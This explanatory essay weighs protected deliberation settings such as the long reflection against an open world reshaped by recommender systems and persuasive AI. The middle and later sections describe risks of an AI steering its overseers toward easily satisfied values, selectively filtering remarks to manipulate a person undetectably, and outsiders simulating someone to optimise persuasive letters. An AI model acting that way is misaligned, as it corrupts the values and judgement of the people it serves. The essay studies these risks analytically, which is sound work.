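# Is a deliberately engineered deliberation environment safer for human values than a technologically disrupted world?

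## The two settings and what "safer" means

A deliberation environment is a setting designed to give people time, good information and protection from outside pressure while they reflect on their values. The open world is ordinary life without that protection, where people form their values while software picks what they read, chatbots argue with them and society changes quickly. Since about 2012, several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed deliberation environments, including some that would last thousands of years. They worry that AI will give people great power over the future while it is also changing what people want. People disagree about whether such a setting would protect human values better than the open world, partly because "safer" can mean at least three things.

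### Value change and value corruption

Suppose Ana, at thirty, cares a good deal about privacy. She would mind a stranger reading her messages even if no harm came of it. In one possible history, she spends ten years using apps that ask for her contacts, then her location, then her photographs, and by forty she has stopped minding. In another, she spends a month in organised discussion with thirty other people. She hears a doctor who researches health records, a police officer and a privacy campaigner, and concludes that she had valued her own privacy too highly relative to other people's health. She ends up caring equally little about privacy in both histories.

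Both histories contain value change, a lasting shift in what a person or a society cares about for its own sake. Learning that an app encrypts its messages doesn't count, because it only changes a factual belief. Wanting cameras on every corner for a week after a burglary doesn't count either, because the desire doesn't last. Value corruption is value change caused by a process that the person would reject if well informed. Because this definition depends on the process and not the result, the same change in values can be corruption in one history and ordinary learning in the other.

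The apps are not necessarily to blame either. Ana learned from experience if she found over ten years that sharing did her no harm. But if designers hid the privacy settings behind misleading buttons, they manipulated her. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, whereas persuasion gives them reasons they can inspect. The organisers of the month could also manipulate her, by inviting speakers from only one side.

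### Three tests that can disagree

The simplest test of safety is whether people's values stay much the same. This test is fairly easy to apply and catches sudden shifts that nobody chose, but it also counts the preservation of bad values as safe. Immanuel Kant was an early proponent of universal democracy who also held that women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth, as Wiblin and Harris (2018) recall in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. A setting that kept the educated opinion of Kant's day stable would have preserved those views on women and race. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) tentatively suggested tying any reshaping of the world to the values humanity holds in 2026, then conceded that past civilisations with the same rule would probably have locked in the obedience of wives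 to husbands.

The endorsement test is whether people accept a change in their values, both before and after it happens. At thirty, Ana gets a full account of what will happen to her, and at forty she gets a full account of what did happen. If she accepts the change both times, or rejects it both times, the verdict is easy. Often her answers will differ. At thirty she may object only because she has not yet had the experience that would change her mind, and at forty she may be content only because her earlier concern has gone.

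A comment in the same discussion describes an extreme case, in which a hypnotist sincerely convinces someone trying to find the prime factors of an enormous number that the answer is 2 × 2. The person is grateful for the information, but their endorsement is no evidence that the answer is right. Another participant replied that the analogy is flawed because a number has the same factors however one looks for them, whereas on some views of ethics there is no answer beyond what a good process of reflection yields. On those views, nobody can check the process against an independent answer, so it matters a great deal whether people would accept the process itself.

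Even that may not settle the matter, because the outcome of reflection can depend on the order in which people meet ideas and experiences, which is called path dependence. If the campaigner had spoken last, Ana might have reached a different conclusion by the end of the month, and she might have endorsed it just as readily.

Correctability, finally, is whether people can still find and undo a mistake. Its opposite is lock-in, a state in which nobody can revise values or institutions any longer. The philosopher William MacAskill emphasizes correctability. In the interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he argues that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery, that we probably make errors as deep, and that we should therefore keep our options open. Wiblin makes the same point when introducing a 2026 interview with MacAskill,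 saying that trying to lock in today's best guesses forever risks building in errors that nobody can yet see. Correctability is attractive because people can agree on it before they agree on which values are right. However, it doesn't ensure that people will want to undo a change, since a person whose values have shifted may be able to go back but not want to.

The apps barely change Ana's values in any single year, so they look better on stability than the month, which changes her values a lot in thirty days. The month probably does better on endorsement, because its arguments were made openly. Either could do better on correctability. After the month, Ana can argue her way back, whereas companies already hold ten years of her data. But if the discussion group's advice becomes a law that abolishes some protection, the month may be harder to undo. A closed community that teaches its children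 to prize privacy and lets nobody question it does very well on stability and has contented members, but it has no way to notice an error.

### The proposed settings

The most hypothetical of the proposals comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of pointing an AI to a procedure for finding values instead of giving it a list of them. Christiano's procedure starts from an emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain. The emulated person thinks in an imaginary environment with powerful resources, and the AI's goal is defined as whatever values the person eventually decides on. Nobody has to run the simulation for the definition to hold, because an AI could reason about the likely outcome. Christiano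 did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but it was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible".

In Dai's 2018 version, the emulated people would live in a safe and supportive virtual environment, where they would work on their values and on further reducing the risks. Dai argued that people will soon have to live in a real environment alien enough to make their values drift, so the virtual one only needs to be better than that. Dai expected the social side to be the hardest part, and thought that a small group of virtual humans might not be enough.

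By 2021 Christiano was describing a setting for biological humans. In it, two rivals, Alice and Bob, each hand their competition over to an AI system that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Meanwhile Alice and Bob think, talk and learn at their own pace. Once they know what they want, they direct the AI systems to use the influence the systems have accumulated accordingly. The competition continues in the background, and the aim is to keep it from determining what Alice and Bob come to value. Christiano imagined people living recognisably human lives, with new generations and small, careful changes. The scheme assumes that the AI systems stay loyal to their owners and are strong enough to protect them.

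The long reflection is the best known and largest of these ideas, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, thinks about its values before taking irreversible steps. MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), described it in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. First the risk of extinction falls to almost nothing. Then perhaps ten billion people, with far more intelligence and knowledge than we have, spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, and hold off from settling the stars or building civilisation in one particular way. MacAskill thought this delay trivial compared with a future of billions of years. Ten thousand years is the same share of one billion years as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

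The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* quotes proposed lengths of "centuries (or more)" from the philosopher Toby Ord, tens of thousands of years from a research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and a million years from another interview with MacAskill. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) places the period second of three stages. *What is existential security* sets out the sequence, in which humanity reaches a state where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflects, then goes on to achieve its potential. Critics doubt that the stages can be separated so neatly.

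The passages MichaelA gathered are more specific about what would happen during the period. MacAskill wants to commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more time, better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more cooperation. AI systems might supply arguments and even new moral experiences, but people would keep the judgement, or hand it over only very gradually. MacAskill calls telling a clever AI to find out what is right and then do it "quite a reckless thing to do". MacAskill also considers dividing the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person alive, and letting people trade, but suspects that many would then fail to reach the correct moral view, if there is one.

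Ord's long reflection is looser than the word "environment" suggests. In a reply to Dai under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he describes it as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved morality over thousands of years, and he is wary of formalising it. On that description, it protects people from extinction and irreversible choices, but not obviously from advertisers. The two settings therefore differ by degree, and a proposal can protect people from one pressure but not another.

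The closest existing thing to an engineered deliberation environment is the citizens' assembly. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them balanced information and expert witnesses, and have them discuss a public question in moderated groups before making recommendations. An assembly lasts days or months, and its members go home between sessions. They usually discuss a policy. These safeguards can also fail. The political scientist Ian Shapiro argues in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (2017) that people with intense preferences and abundant resources can all too easily hijack institutions meant to encourage deliberation.

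### Three pressures of the open world

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees next, typically by predicting what the person will click, watch or buy. These actions reflect some parts of a person's values more than others. A commenter under Dai's essay distinguishes wanting something beforehand, enjoying it at the time and approving of it afterwards, and argues that wanting has an outsized influence on what people do. If so, a program that learns only from clicks will favour what people want over what they enjoy or approve of, and may strengthen those wants through repetition, even if nobody set out to change what the user cares about.

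Persuasive AI is more direct, because a chatbot can argue with one person at a time, fit its case to that person's replies and never tire. Some of this is persuasion in the good sense, and some may be manipulation on behalf of whoever runs the system. In between, an AI that is sincerely trying to help could produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. Dai counts people's susceptibility to flattery and plausible-sounding philosophy among the human flaws that will be hard to fix even with AI assistance.

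Rapid social change can lead people's judgement astray without anyone persuading them. Machine-learning researchers use the term distributional shift for a move to situations unlike those in which a judgement or a system was formed, where it may fail. Ana formed her sense of privacy among neighbours and letters, and it may not help her judge software that infers her mood from her typing. Such shifts are expected to be large. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) likens the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in every domain, to the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, and ranks it above the printing press and the steam engine. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

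### How to read the evidence

Much of the evidence on these pressures comes from randomised trials. Researchers randomly choose which participants get a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a weekend of discussion, and then compare the average results of those who got it with those who didn't. Random assignment means the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Records of everyday use lack this advantage. If heavy app users care less about privacy, the apps may have reduced their concern, or people who already cared less may have installed more apps.

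Suppose a trial measures concern for privacy on a scale from 0 to 100. The untreated group averages 60 and the treated group 56, and the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers in a group, is 20. The effect is a fall of 4 points, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person scores at the 42nd percentile of the untreated group. Expressing effects in SD lets readers compare studies that used different scales. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small shift across a whole electorate can decide a referendum. Other studies report shares of people. If the share who refuse to reveal their location falls from 50 to 42 per cent, the fall is 8 percentage points, which is 16 per cent of the original share.

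An average can also hide individual changes. If half the group moves up ten points and the other half moves down ten, the average effect is zero even though everyone has changed. A trial that switches off one person's feed for six weeks leaves that person's friends, employer and laws unchanged, so it cannot measure how feeds affect a whole society over a generation.

The larger gap is between opinions and values. Most experiments ask about opinions, such as whether the police should have access to phone records. Ana might change her answer because she has learned how often such records solve crimes, while still caring about privacy as much as before. Her answer might also stay the same while she gradually loses her reasons for it. Opinion shifts are better evidence of value change when they last for months, when they appear across several unrelated questions that involve the same value, and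 when people give something up to act on them. Few studies can check all of that, so evidence about opinions is only indirect evidence about values.

No study appears to have compared the two settings directly. The more ambitious deliberation environments exist only as proposals, and design work on them is at an early stage. In *Long Reflection Reading List*, Aldred (2024) suggests learning from the United States Constitution, the United Nations and a few treaties, and calls for case studies of how they came about. A direct test would randomly assign people to a protected setting or to ordinary life with its feeds and chatbots, track their values for years, and ask them before and after whether they accept what happens to them. Experiments on organised deliberation come closest when they include a control group that carries on with ordinary life, but a few days of discussing policy is a poor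 substitute for a setting in which people would reconsider what they live for.

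## The case for shielding deliberation from outside pressure

No one has directly tested the two settings against each other, so the case for a deliberation environment rests mainly on argument. In two short 2018 posts on the Alignment Forum, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai argued that people will judge moral questions more reliably in a familiar, safe setting than when new technology has put them in strange situations and powerful agents are trying to influence them.

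### Moral judgement outside its range

Dai first compared human moral judgement with machine learning. A program that recognises animals may fail under distributional shift. It may also fail on an adversarial example, an input built to fool it, such as a picture of a cat with a few pixels altered so that the program labels it a lorry. Dai saw no reason to think that human moral judgement lacks these weaknesses, since it too developed from a narrow range of situations.

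Dai had earlier thought of human failings as something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare circumstances. The comparison with machine learning suggested the stronger claim that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and often behave badly outside it.

The next step in the argument is that AI will take people out of that region, even if it does what its owners ask. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or offer them something far more addictive than today's video games. Even trying to find out what someone wants could do harm. Suppose an AI tests ten thousand possible ways of life on Ana and picks the one she rates highest. That may be the life she would value most, or the one she most overrates. The more lives the AI tests, the more likely it is to pick one she has overrated.

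Other agents may also exploit the weakness on purpose, and Dai expected attack to be easier than defence. An AI learning to manipulate Ana can check whether she has accepted the intended view or started doing what its owner wants, but nobody knows how to tell manipulation from useful information in every case, so an AI learning to protect her has no clear measure of success. Cutting her off from everyone would keep manipulators out, but Dai thought it would badly damage her moral development. Dai also expected people who think their values are simple to have an advantage, because they can tell their AI to block any message that might change their minds, while someone who is still unsure what is right needs to keep listening.

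Dai's 2018 design would therefore give an AI the ultimate goal of serving the values that the emulated people in their safe virtual environment would settle on after reflection. Computing those values directly would be impractical at first, so the designers would give the AI a hint that it can make progress by learning from actual humans. If the actual humans later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work from the original goal.

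A commenter asked how someone's values could be wrong about a situation if those values are the only standard available. Faced with two completely alien situations, the commenter expected to feel indifferent between them, not to rank them at random. Dai had no formal answer, but compared a random extrapolation of someone's values to a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, which few people would regard as authoritative. Dai then suggested that people's values apply to their mental models of the world, and that in a sufficiently alien situation their ability to build those models fails before their values do. Ineffective charities may exploit a milder version of this failure by fooling the part of the mind that estimates how much good a gift does. A donor who falls for one has made a factual mistake without changing values. Some of the damage Dai feared is therefore factual error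 rather than value corruption, and better information might repair it without any special setting.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was weaker than it looked because people can reason explicitly and notice when a problem is beyond them. He argued that explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures very close to those they learned from. Dai replied that reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. In the shorter run it is often wrong, and Dai suggested Nazism and cults as examples of people exploiting the weaknesses of others. If Dai is right, a deliberation environment would at least supply the time and the friendly company, though it would not make everyone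 a good reasoner.

### What people learn only by living through it

Shah's main objection was that people in a situation often deserve more trust than people who reason about it from somewhere safe. Distributional shift affects both groups, since someone who has spent years in a calm, familiar place is poorly prepared to judge life outside it. Shah mentioned worries about paternalism in charity, where donors decide from a distance what others need, and gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens.

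In 2008 Hitchens described in *Vanity Fair* how he had volunteered for waterboarding, an interrogation technique in which pouring water over a person's covered face makes them start to drown. In the version told by a writer whom Shah quoted, Hitchens had considered the technique acceptable, tried it and quickly changed his mind. The writer found it hard to say what Hitchens had learned, because he must already have known that waterboarding was very unpleasant. The writer compared the case to Mary's room, a thought experiment about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any, and who still seems to learn something when she first sees red.

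The first half of the story is less certain than the second. The American Civil Liberties Union wrote in *Christopher Hitchens Admits Waterboarding Is Torture* (2008) that Hitchens had previously discounted the idea that waterboarding was torture, but it cited no source. For *Did Christopher Hitchens change his mind about waterboarding*, a blogger searched his earlier articles and wrote to people who had known him. In one article, Hitchens had called an interrogation that included waterboarding "rough". Malcolm Nance, a military officer who had discussed the subject with him, replied that Hitchens had been "a proponent of torture" until the experience changed his mind. That conflicts with Hitchens's published opposition to torture, and the blogger suspected that Nance had misunderstood him. The blogger still judged the story "probably true", but a reader replied that if this was the best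 evidence, there was no evidence.

Even if the story is true, it may not show a change in values. If Hitchens had always opposed torture and only doubted that waterboarding was torture, the experience corrected a belief without changing his values. Other people might not have been moved. Time's *Hitchens gets waterboarded* doubted that his account would persuade supporters of the practice, since many of them favored it because it was torture. The example is better evidence that some things are hard to learn from descriptions than that hardship improves people's values.

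Hitchens's waterboarding also fits a deliberation environment better than Shah first supposed, because he chose the experience and it was brief. Shah had taken the proposal to mean that people would work out their values entirely from afar. Christiano replied that people could choose to have an experience if they believed it would improve their views. Dai added that they could try even waterboarding once they had worked out how to do so safely. Unlike people in the open world, they would not have to face strange new experiences before they were ready. After this clarification, Shah withdrew the claim about trusting people in the open world more.

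Shah did not resolve one difficulty, which is that people in comfortable surroundings might decline to be waterboarded even though they needed the experience to decide what should happen to others. They would also have to judge whether it was safe before knowing what it was like. Hitchens reported that he had since woken up trying to push the bedcovers off his face, and that he felt smothered when he was short of breath. A right to seek out any experience is useful only if people exercise it, and some will have good reasons not to.

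### Gut feeling as a check on theory

Another participant in the discussion of Dai's posts argued that reflection does not protect people, because it can lead almost anywhere, and that instinct stops them from acting on reflection's worst conclusions. For example, someone's theory of society might call for killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and the safeguard would be the feeling that killing so many people is wrong. If this participant is right, giving people centuries to build theories could be more dangerous than leaving them to their ordinary lives.

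Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience too, and gave an example in which they offer little guidance. A player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter whether the player saves it first, or ever intends to resume it? What if another copy on the same computer contains identical creatures? Refusing to shut anything down could also be a mistake, because running the game uses resources that might do more good elsewhere.

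One reader tried to settle these questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the great wrong is to irreversibly destroy something unique. On this view, the player may save the game and shut it down as long as there is a chance of resuming it, and identical copies are expendable. Dai responded with a case of two creatures on separate computers. The first can see that the second is suffering terribly, with no prospect of relief, and can destroy it by pressing a button. As Dai read the principle, the first creature should not press the button, because the second is a unique source of knowledge and its suffering doesn't count. Dai thought that couldn't be right. Dai was testing a theory against an intuition about suffering, much as the original objector recommended.

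Dai conceded that reflection goes wrong "pretty often" and came to regard intuition and explicit reasoning as checks on each other. Both can still fail together, such as when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true, and they can disagree without it being clear which is wrong. Because intuition serves as a check on reasoning, the familiarity of a deliberation environment matters as much as its freedom from outside pressure. In familiar surroundings, people still encounter situations like those that formed their intuitions, so they can use those intuitions to notice when an argument goes wrong. A setting with unlimited time for theory but little ordinary life would weaken that check.

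### Letting AI systems do the competing

While Dai's argument is about people's minds, Christiano's plan to "decouple" deliberation from competition is about the world around them. Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning, talking and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. It rewards people for becoming whatever helps them win, for handing decisions to whichever AI is available first, and for adopting ideas that spread well whether or not they are true. Christiano expects AI to accelerate competition over the coming century and fears that competition will change people's values as it does.

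Alice and Bob, the rivals in Christiano's example, could agree to pause their competition until they have worked out what they want. A real pause would have to cover much more than fighting, because a factory that Bob builds in the meantime could give him an advantage afterwards. They could instead compete first and think later, which is possible to some extent without AI, but by then years of rivalry would have changed them both.

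Decoupling means that the outcome of deliberation does not depend on how the competition goes. One way to achieve this is a pause, in which deliberation finishes before competition starts. Handing the competition to AI systems is meant to achieve the same independence while deliberation and competition continue at the same time, so nobody has to persuade the whole world to stop competing.

The plan works only if taking time to think does not put people at a serious disadvantage. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, had already described the condition this requires. For any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans must have an equivalent one that gains them about as much influence. That influence must also be flexible, so they can use it for whatever they later decide is worthwhile.

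In the comments, Dai doubted that this would hold, because an AI that defers to Alice will also defer to her mistakes, which AI systems without such an owner could exploit. Alice may not even understand the subtler strategies she is supposed to copy. Christiano replied that a sensible instruction would be broad, such as to acquire influence that Alice can use later, rather than specific, such as to start a car company. But he worried about people who don't care about the distant future, or who give their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems a good idea at the time.

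Small disadvantages would compound. If Alice and Bob start with equal wealth, and Alice's careful AI earns 4 per cent a year while Bob's reckless one earns 5, Bob will have 2.6 times as much as Alice after a century. Loyalty might put an AI at such a disadvantage. An AI that accepts only successors with exactly its owner's values has to check each one, so an AI that accepts any powerful successor can expand faster. Partly for this reason, one critic of decoupling thinks it at least 30 per cent likely that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely.

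In Christiano's plan, biological humans would deliberate for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation, but Christiano later conceded that this might not be realistic. Humanity as a whole would lose little by waiting. Christiano estimated the loss at about a billionth of the future's value per year, so even a 10,000-year delay would lose only a thousandth of one per cent. One side that waited alone could lose much more if rivals can claim the resources of nearby stars by arriving first. Christiano therefore expected people to make some agreements quickly, so that those who wanted to think slowly would not lose out.

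### How persuasion gets back in

Talking to other people is part of deliberation. They know things that Alice doesn't, their company helps to keep her sane, and those who hold an unfamiliar view can explain it better than its opponents can. Alice and Bob also need to talk to reach a shared decision. But in any conversation, Bob can leave out inconvenient facts or play on Alice's fears, so competition can return through the activity that the plan is meant to protect. Competition may also give each of them a reason to become smarter faster than the other, when both would rather take their time.

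An equally capable AI on Alice's side could help. Christiano reasoned that if her AI has all the information Bob's AI has, no message can push her AI's own conclusions in a direction Bob can predict, because it will already have accounted for the attempt. Bob's AI could use a subtler attack that is harder to detect, drafting five remarks that a sincere person might make and sending the one most likely to move Alice towards Bob's view. Each remark looks innocent, but over hundreds of conversations the selection could badly mislead her. Her AI may notice that the conversations keep favouring the same view, but it never sees the discarded remarks, so it may be unable to tell whether Bob is steering her or the better arguments support that view.

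Christiano thought this gap arises only when the answer depends on something other people know that Alice and her AI do not, or when she has deliberately chosen to rely on other people's judgement. Those conditions are common, since learning from others is one of the main reasons for talking to them. More persuasive AI would make the problem worse, but filtered conversation can mislead people at any level of technology.

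Alice and Bob could separate and think alone for a long time, though they would learn nothing from each other. Bob might return with hostile intentions, and Alice would have trouble finding out. They could agree in advance not to manipulate each other or race ahead, if they could define manipulation well enough to enforce the agreement. Christiano did not expect complete separation to be possible.

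News of the competition can also reach Alice and Bob while they deliberate. As long as neither knows who will end up more powerful, both have reason to promise fair treatment. If Alice learns halfway through that her AI has won, she has less reason to compromise. They could agree not to learn the result until they have settled on something better, but they would have to do so before they knew very much, and the AI systems protecting them would have another secret to keep.

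### Actual and hypothetical deliberation

Christiano's 2012 procedure avoided outside pressure because it was hypothetical, and nothing in the real world could interrupt an imagined person. He later preferred actual deliberation, in which living people think for as long as they need while an AI keeps them safe and preserves their options, then follows their decisions. He expected this to be safer and easier to build. It doesn't require formally defining an imaginary process or working out what people "would have said" had they stayed safe.

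Actual deliberation, however, brings the AI into contact with the people whose judgement is supposed to guide it. The AI defends them against other AI systems and provides what they need to think well. If its goal is simply to satisfy whatever values they end up with, it can succeed by steering them towards values that are easy to satisfy. Christiano has sketched a formula that would penalise such tampering, but it works only if people, with AI help, can detect the tampering when it happens.

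Vladimir Nesov, whose hint to Dai led to the 2018 design, replied that this contact is the weak point. An AI has to act before people have finished deliberating, and its early decisions may be badly wrong. If the deliberation is an actual process, those decisions change the lives, and perhaps the values, of the people taking part. A hypothetical deliberation is like a specific program that the AI has not yet run. As long as it is defined to exclude the AI, early errors can't change the answer, and the AI can correct itself as it computes that answer more precisely.

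Nesov admitted that hypothetical deliberation might be harder to set up, because its designers must specify the imagined people well enough that small errors don't turn them into people with different values. Christiano thought an AI could reason usefully about a person without a perfect copy, just as people already predict one another. Nesov answered that for this purpose the prediction has to reproduce how the person decides, so an error in the prediction could become an error in the values. As a compromise, Nesov suggested that actual deliberation could provide a period of stability that people use to define a sound hypothetical process.

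Participants in an actual process can later say whether they endorse what happened to them, although tampering might have altered their answers. If the process is hypothetical, people can only examine its conclusion and consider whether they trust the method that produced it. Nesov's version protects better against an AI's early mistakes, but only if the designers have not already made worse mistakes in defining the process.

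### What the case takes for granted

Every version of the case relies on a trustworthy protector. Christiano's is an AI that stays loyal and can hold off all other AIs. Shah imagined highly trained human supervisors, from whom AI systems would learn to judge whether people were ready for a particular technology. Dai asked whether such supervisors would also have to stop anyone else from running an AI without the same training, and whether that much power would corrupt them. Shah agreed that it might, but wasn't sure that this ruled the idea out. If the protector proved untrustworthy, people could be worse off than in the open world, where no single guardian controls what everyone hears.

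People must also be willing to enter the deliberation environment. Limits on persuasion would hurt people who can afford advertising or are good at shouting opponents down, and Christiano expected some of them to use these advantages to fight the plan before the limits took effect. Others may go on arguing online and tell their AI not to interfere. People who are certain of their values have little reason to want a place to reconsider them, so the first residents might be those who need it least. If most people stayed outside, the environment could protect its residents' values but have little effect on society's.

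Finally, people must enter with values that are still sound enough to build on. Dai pointed out that even if isolation stops values and standards of reasoning from drifting, it doesn't correct drift that has already happened. If everyone has shifted in the same direction, comparing residents with one another won't reveal it. The problem may also long predate cable news and social media. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in ways that discredit them. For instance, if people favour their own group because doing so helped their ancestors survive, the strength of that feeling is poor evidence that it is right. Residents might discover such an error through reflection, unless the same history also influenced which arguments they find convincing.

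## How a protected setting could distort values

A deliberation environment could change its residents' values for the worse even if the protector is trustworthy and the residents are willing and start with sound values, because somebody has to decide whom they meet, what they read first and when they stop deliberating. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor separates the choices that every designer has to make from the failures that a good design could in theory prevent. Gloor writes as a moral anti-realist, someone who thinks no moral truths exist independently of what people care about.

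In Gloor's generous example of a protected setting, Ana might move into a comfortable house beside a forest lake while the outside world stands still. A well-meaning superintelligent adviser answers her questions and runs experiments in virtual reality, many of them on simulated copies of her. One copy grows up in a poorer family, and another encounters a social movement in San Francisco instead of Oxford. Ana can talk to simulated philosophers and read the reports her copies write. When she has finished, she gives the adviser a precise statement of her values, or lets a copy she trusts do it for her.

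### Choices that no designer can avoid

Any amount of company, including none, can influence Ana's conclusions. If she spends years alone in the house, loneliness and boredom may affect her thinking. If she brings her brother, she may come to share his values because she loves him. If she brings strangers, she may argue to impress them. Groups of like-minded people can also talk one another into more extreme views.

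The order in which Ana meets ideas can also affect her values. Gloor cites a model of deliberation in which people become more attached to their principles each time their views fit together. Suppose one copy of Ana spends a year reading about privacy, settles on a consistent position, and only then studies what doctors could learn from health records. Another copy does the same reading in reverse order. Both end up knowing the same facts, but each may cling to whichever concern came first. Ana could learn this from the experiments, but not which copy to believe. Gloor calls values "under-defined" when nothing about a person determines which of several answers is really theirs.

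Even an adviser built to be neutral has to present an issue in some way. If Ana asks whether the police should be able to read private messages, the adviser can begin with a child the police might have rescued or an innocent person whose secrets they exposed. An adviser that wrongly believes it knows her values better than she does could do more harm. Designers can try to prevent that, but Gloor suspects complete neutrality is an illusion. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that even an adviser limited to asking questions could be neutral, since something must determine which questions it asks.

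Lang also describes an "Anchoring Problem". If Ana's values change during her stay, the adviser can keep helping her live by the values she arrived with, which may prevent her from growing, or it can follow her new ones, which may reinforce a mistake. The adviser may even have caused the change. Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out where Ana's stated values, her hopes for herself and her behaviour conflict, and asks whether she has changed her mind or merely lapsed. It accepts a radical change only with an equally radical justification, and Ana takes part in every decision. This should make her values harder to hijack, although the adviser still has to judge which justifications are good enough.

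The calm of the house may affect what Ana cares about. Gloor quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares on the desperation of people who would gladly devote their lives to the world's hundredth biggest problem, but can't because ninety-nine are worse. In a paused world, Ana has nobody to lift out of poverty and no factory farm to close. Thinking about ethics may feel less like a mission and more like a personal project, such as writing a novel. She may decide that helping others matters less than she used to think, simply because nobody around her needs help. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly suggests that moral philosophy may have to take place within ordinary life rather than in something like a vacuum. Urgency can also distort judgement, so a designer cannot solve the problem just by reintroducing emergencies. Citizens' assemblies compromise by sending members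 home between sessions, but this also exposes them to their social media feeds again.

Gloor argues that someone who decides which experiments to run on her own copies, or whether to trust a version of herself with a wider range of emotions, already relies on her values. If she is competent to make those choices, she may be at least as competent to decide before she enters that cruelty is wrong, because people have far more practice with basic moral questions than with designing virtual lives. Ana therefore can't postpone every conviction until she is inside. Gloor still recommends an open mind to anyone who doesn't yet know the main options, since intelligent and decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them.

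### Failures that a good design might prevent

The house could be too strange. After thirty years of unlimited choice, Ana might have a breakdown, or declare whatever she values that afternoon to be her final answer so that she can leave. The hasty answer is more dangerous than the breakdown if an AI will act on it forever. A long waiting period in which she could withdraw her answer would help.

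The person deliberating might also become addicted to simulations. In Gloor's example, someone asks for a simulation to learn how to weigh pleasure against pain, then spends centuries in pleasure simulations and forgets why they came. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a similar setting in which a crowd of the person's copies supports and scrutinises any copy that tries something risky. This safeguard works only if the copies cooperate, and Gloor notes that simulated people may not always want to play their parts.

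Some arguments persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. If Ana asks for the arguments that most people find convincing, she may get these along with the good ones. Gloor imagines a story, similar to Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, that converts nearly everyone who reads it. Gloor also imagines a sweet so delicious that people abandon their other values to get more of it, which might feel to them like discovering a morality based on sweets.

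A reader of Carlsmith's work proposed a quarantine in which several copies of a person would follow a dangerous line of thought in a locked room. A supervisor would read their conclusion only if every copy passed a lie-detector test while reporting that nothing had corrupted them. But a thoroughly corrupted copy would sincerely believe that report and pass. A critic of a related design, in which many short-lived copies of one person pass notes to each other, pointed out that one copy's false revelation could spread to the rest. Averaging the results of repeated runs would remove random errors, but not errors the person tends to make.

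Finally, Gloor warns that outsiders might simulate the setting to try to influence what people conclude there. For example, they could test a million letters on a simulated Ana and send the real Ana whichever worked best. The more power depends on her final statement, the more such an attack is worth. Attackers may need to influence only one person here, rather than the millions they would have to influence to change a society's values in the open world.

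Gloor thinks these failures are avoidable in theory but may be hard to avoid in practice. Nobody has built such an environment, so nobody knows how often the failures would occur.

### Different ideals, different values

Carlsmith's objection would apply even to a setting with none of these failures. He examines the popular view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value after learning all the facts and thinking carefully. The view is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about their own values without assuming that objective moral truths exist. But there are many ways to idealise someone, and they may lead to different values.

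Joe Carlsmith imagines acquiring so much information that his brain grows to the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light reflecting off tiny machines. He can't explain why in terms the original Joe would understand, and he says the patterns probably aren't conscious. The original Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have become an alien.

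A more everyday case would be a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He might call that change brainwashing now, but would call it an insight once he had read the novel. It is unclear whether an ideal process of reflection would include reading it.

Carlsmith finds no neutral way to answer. Requiring full information isn't enough, because people may still learn the same facts in different orders, and facts alone don't determine how to weigh conflicting desires. Ana could choose the procedure she currently prefers, but she may be torn between several, or her preference may be a mistake. If the procedure led her to stop caring about her friends, she could reasonably blame it. Asking which procedure an idealised Ana would choose is circular, like using the best voting system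 to elect the best voting system. That test is also too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

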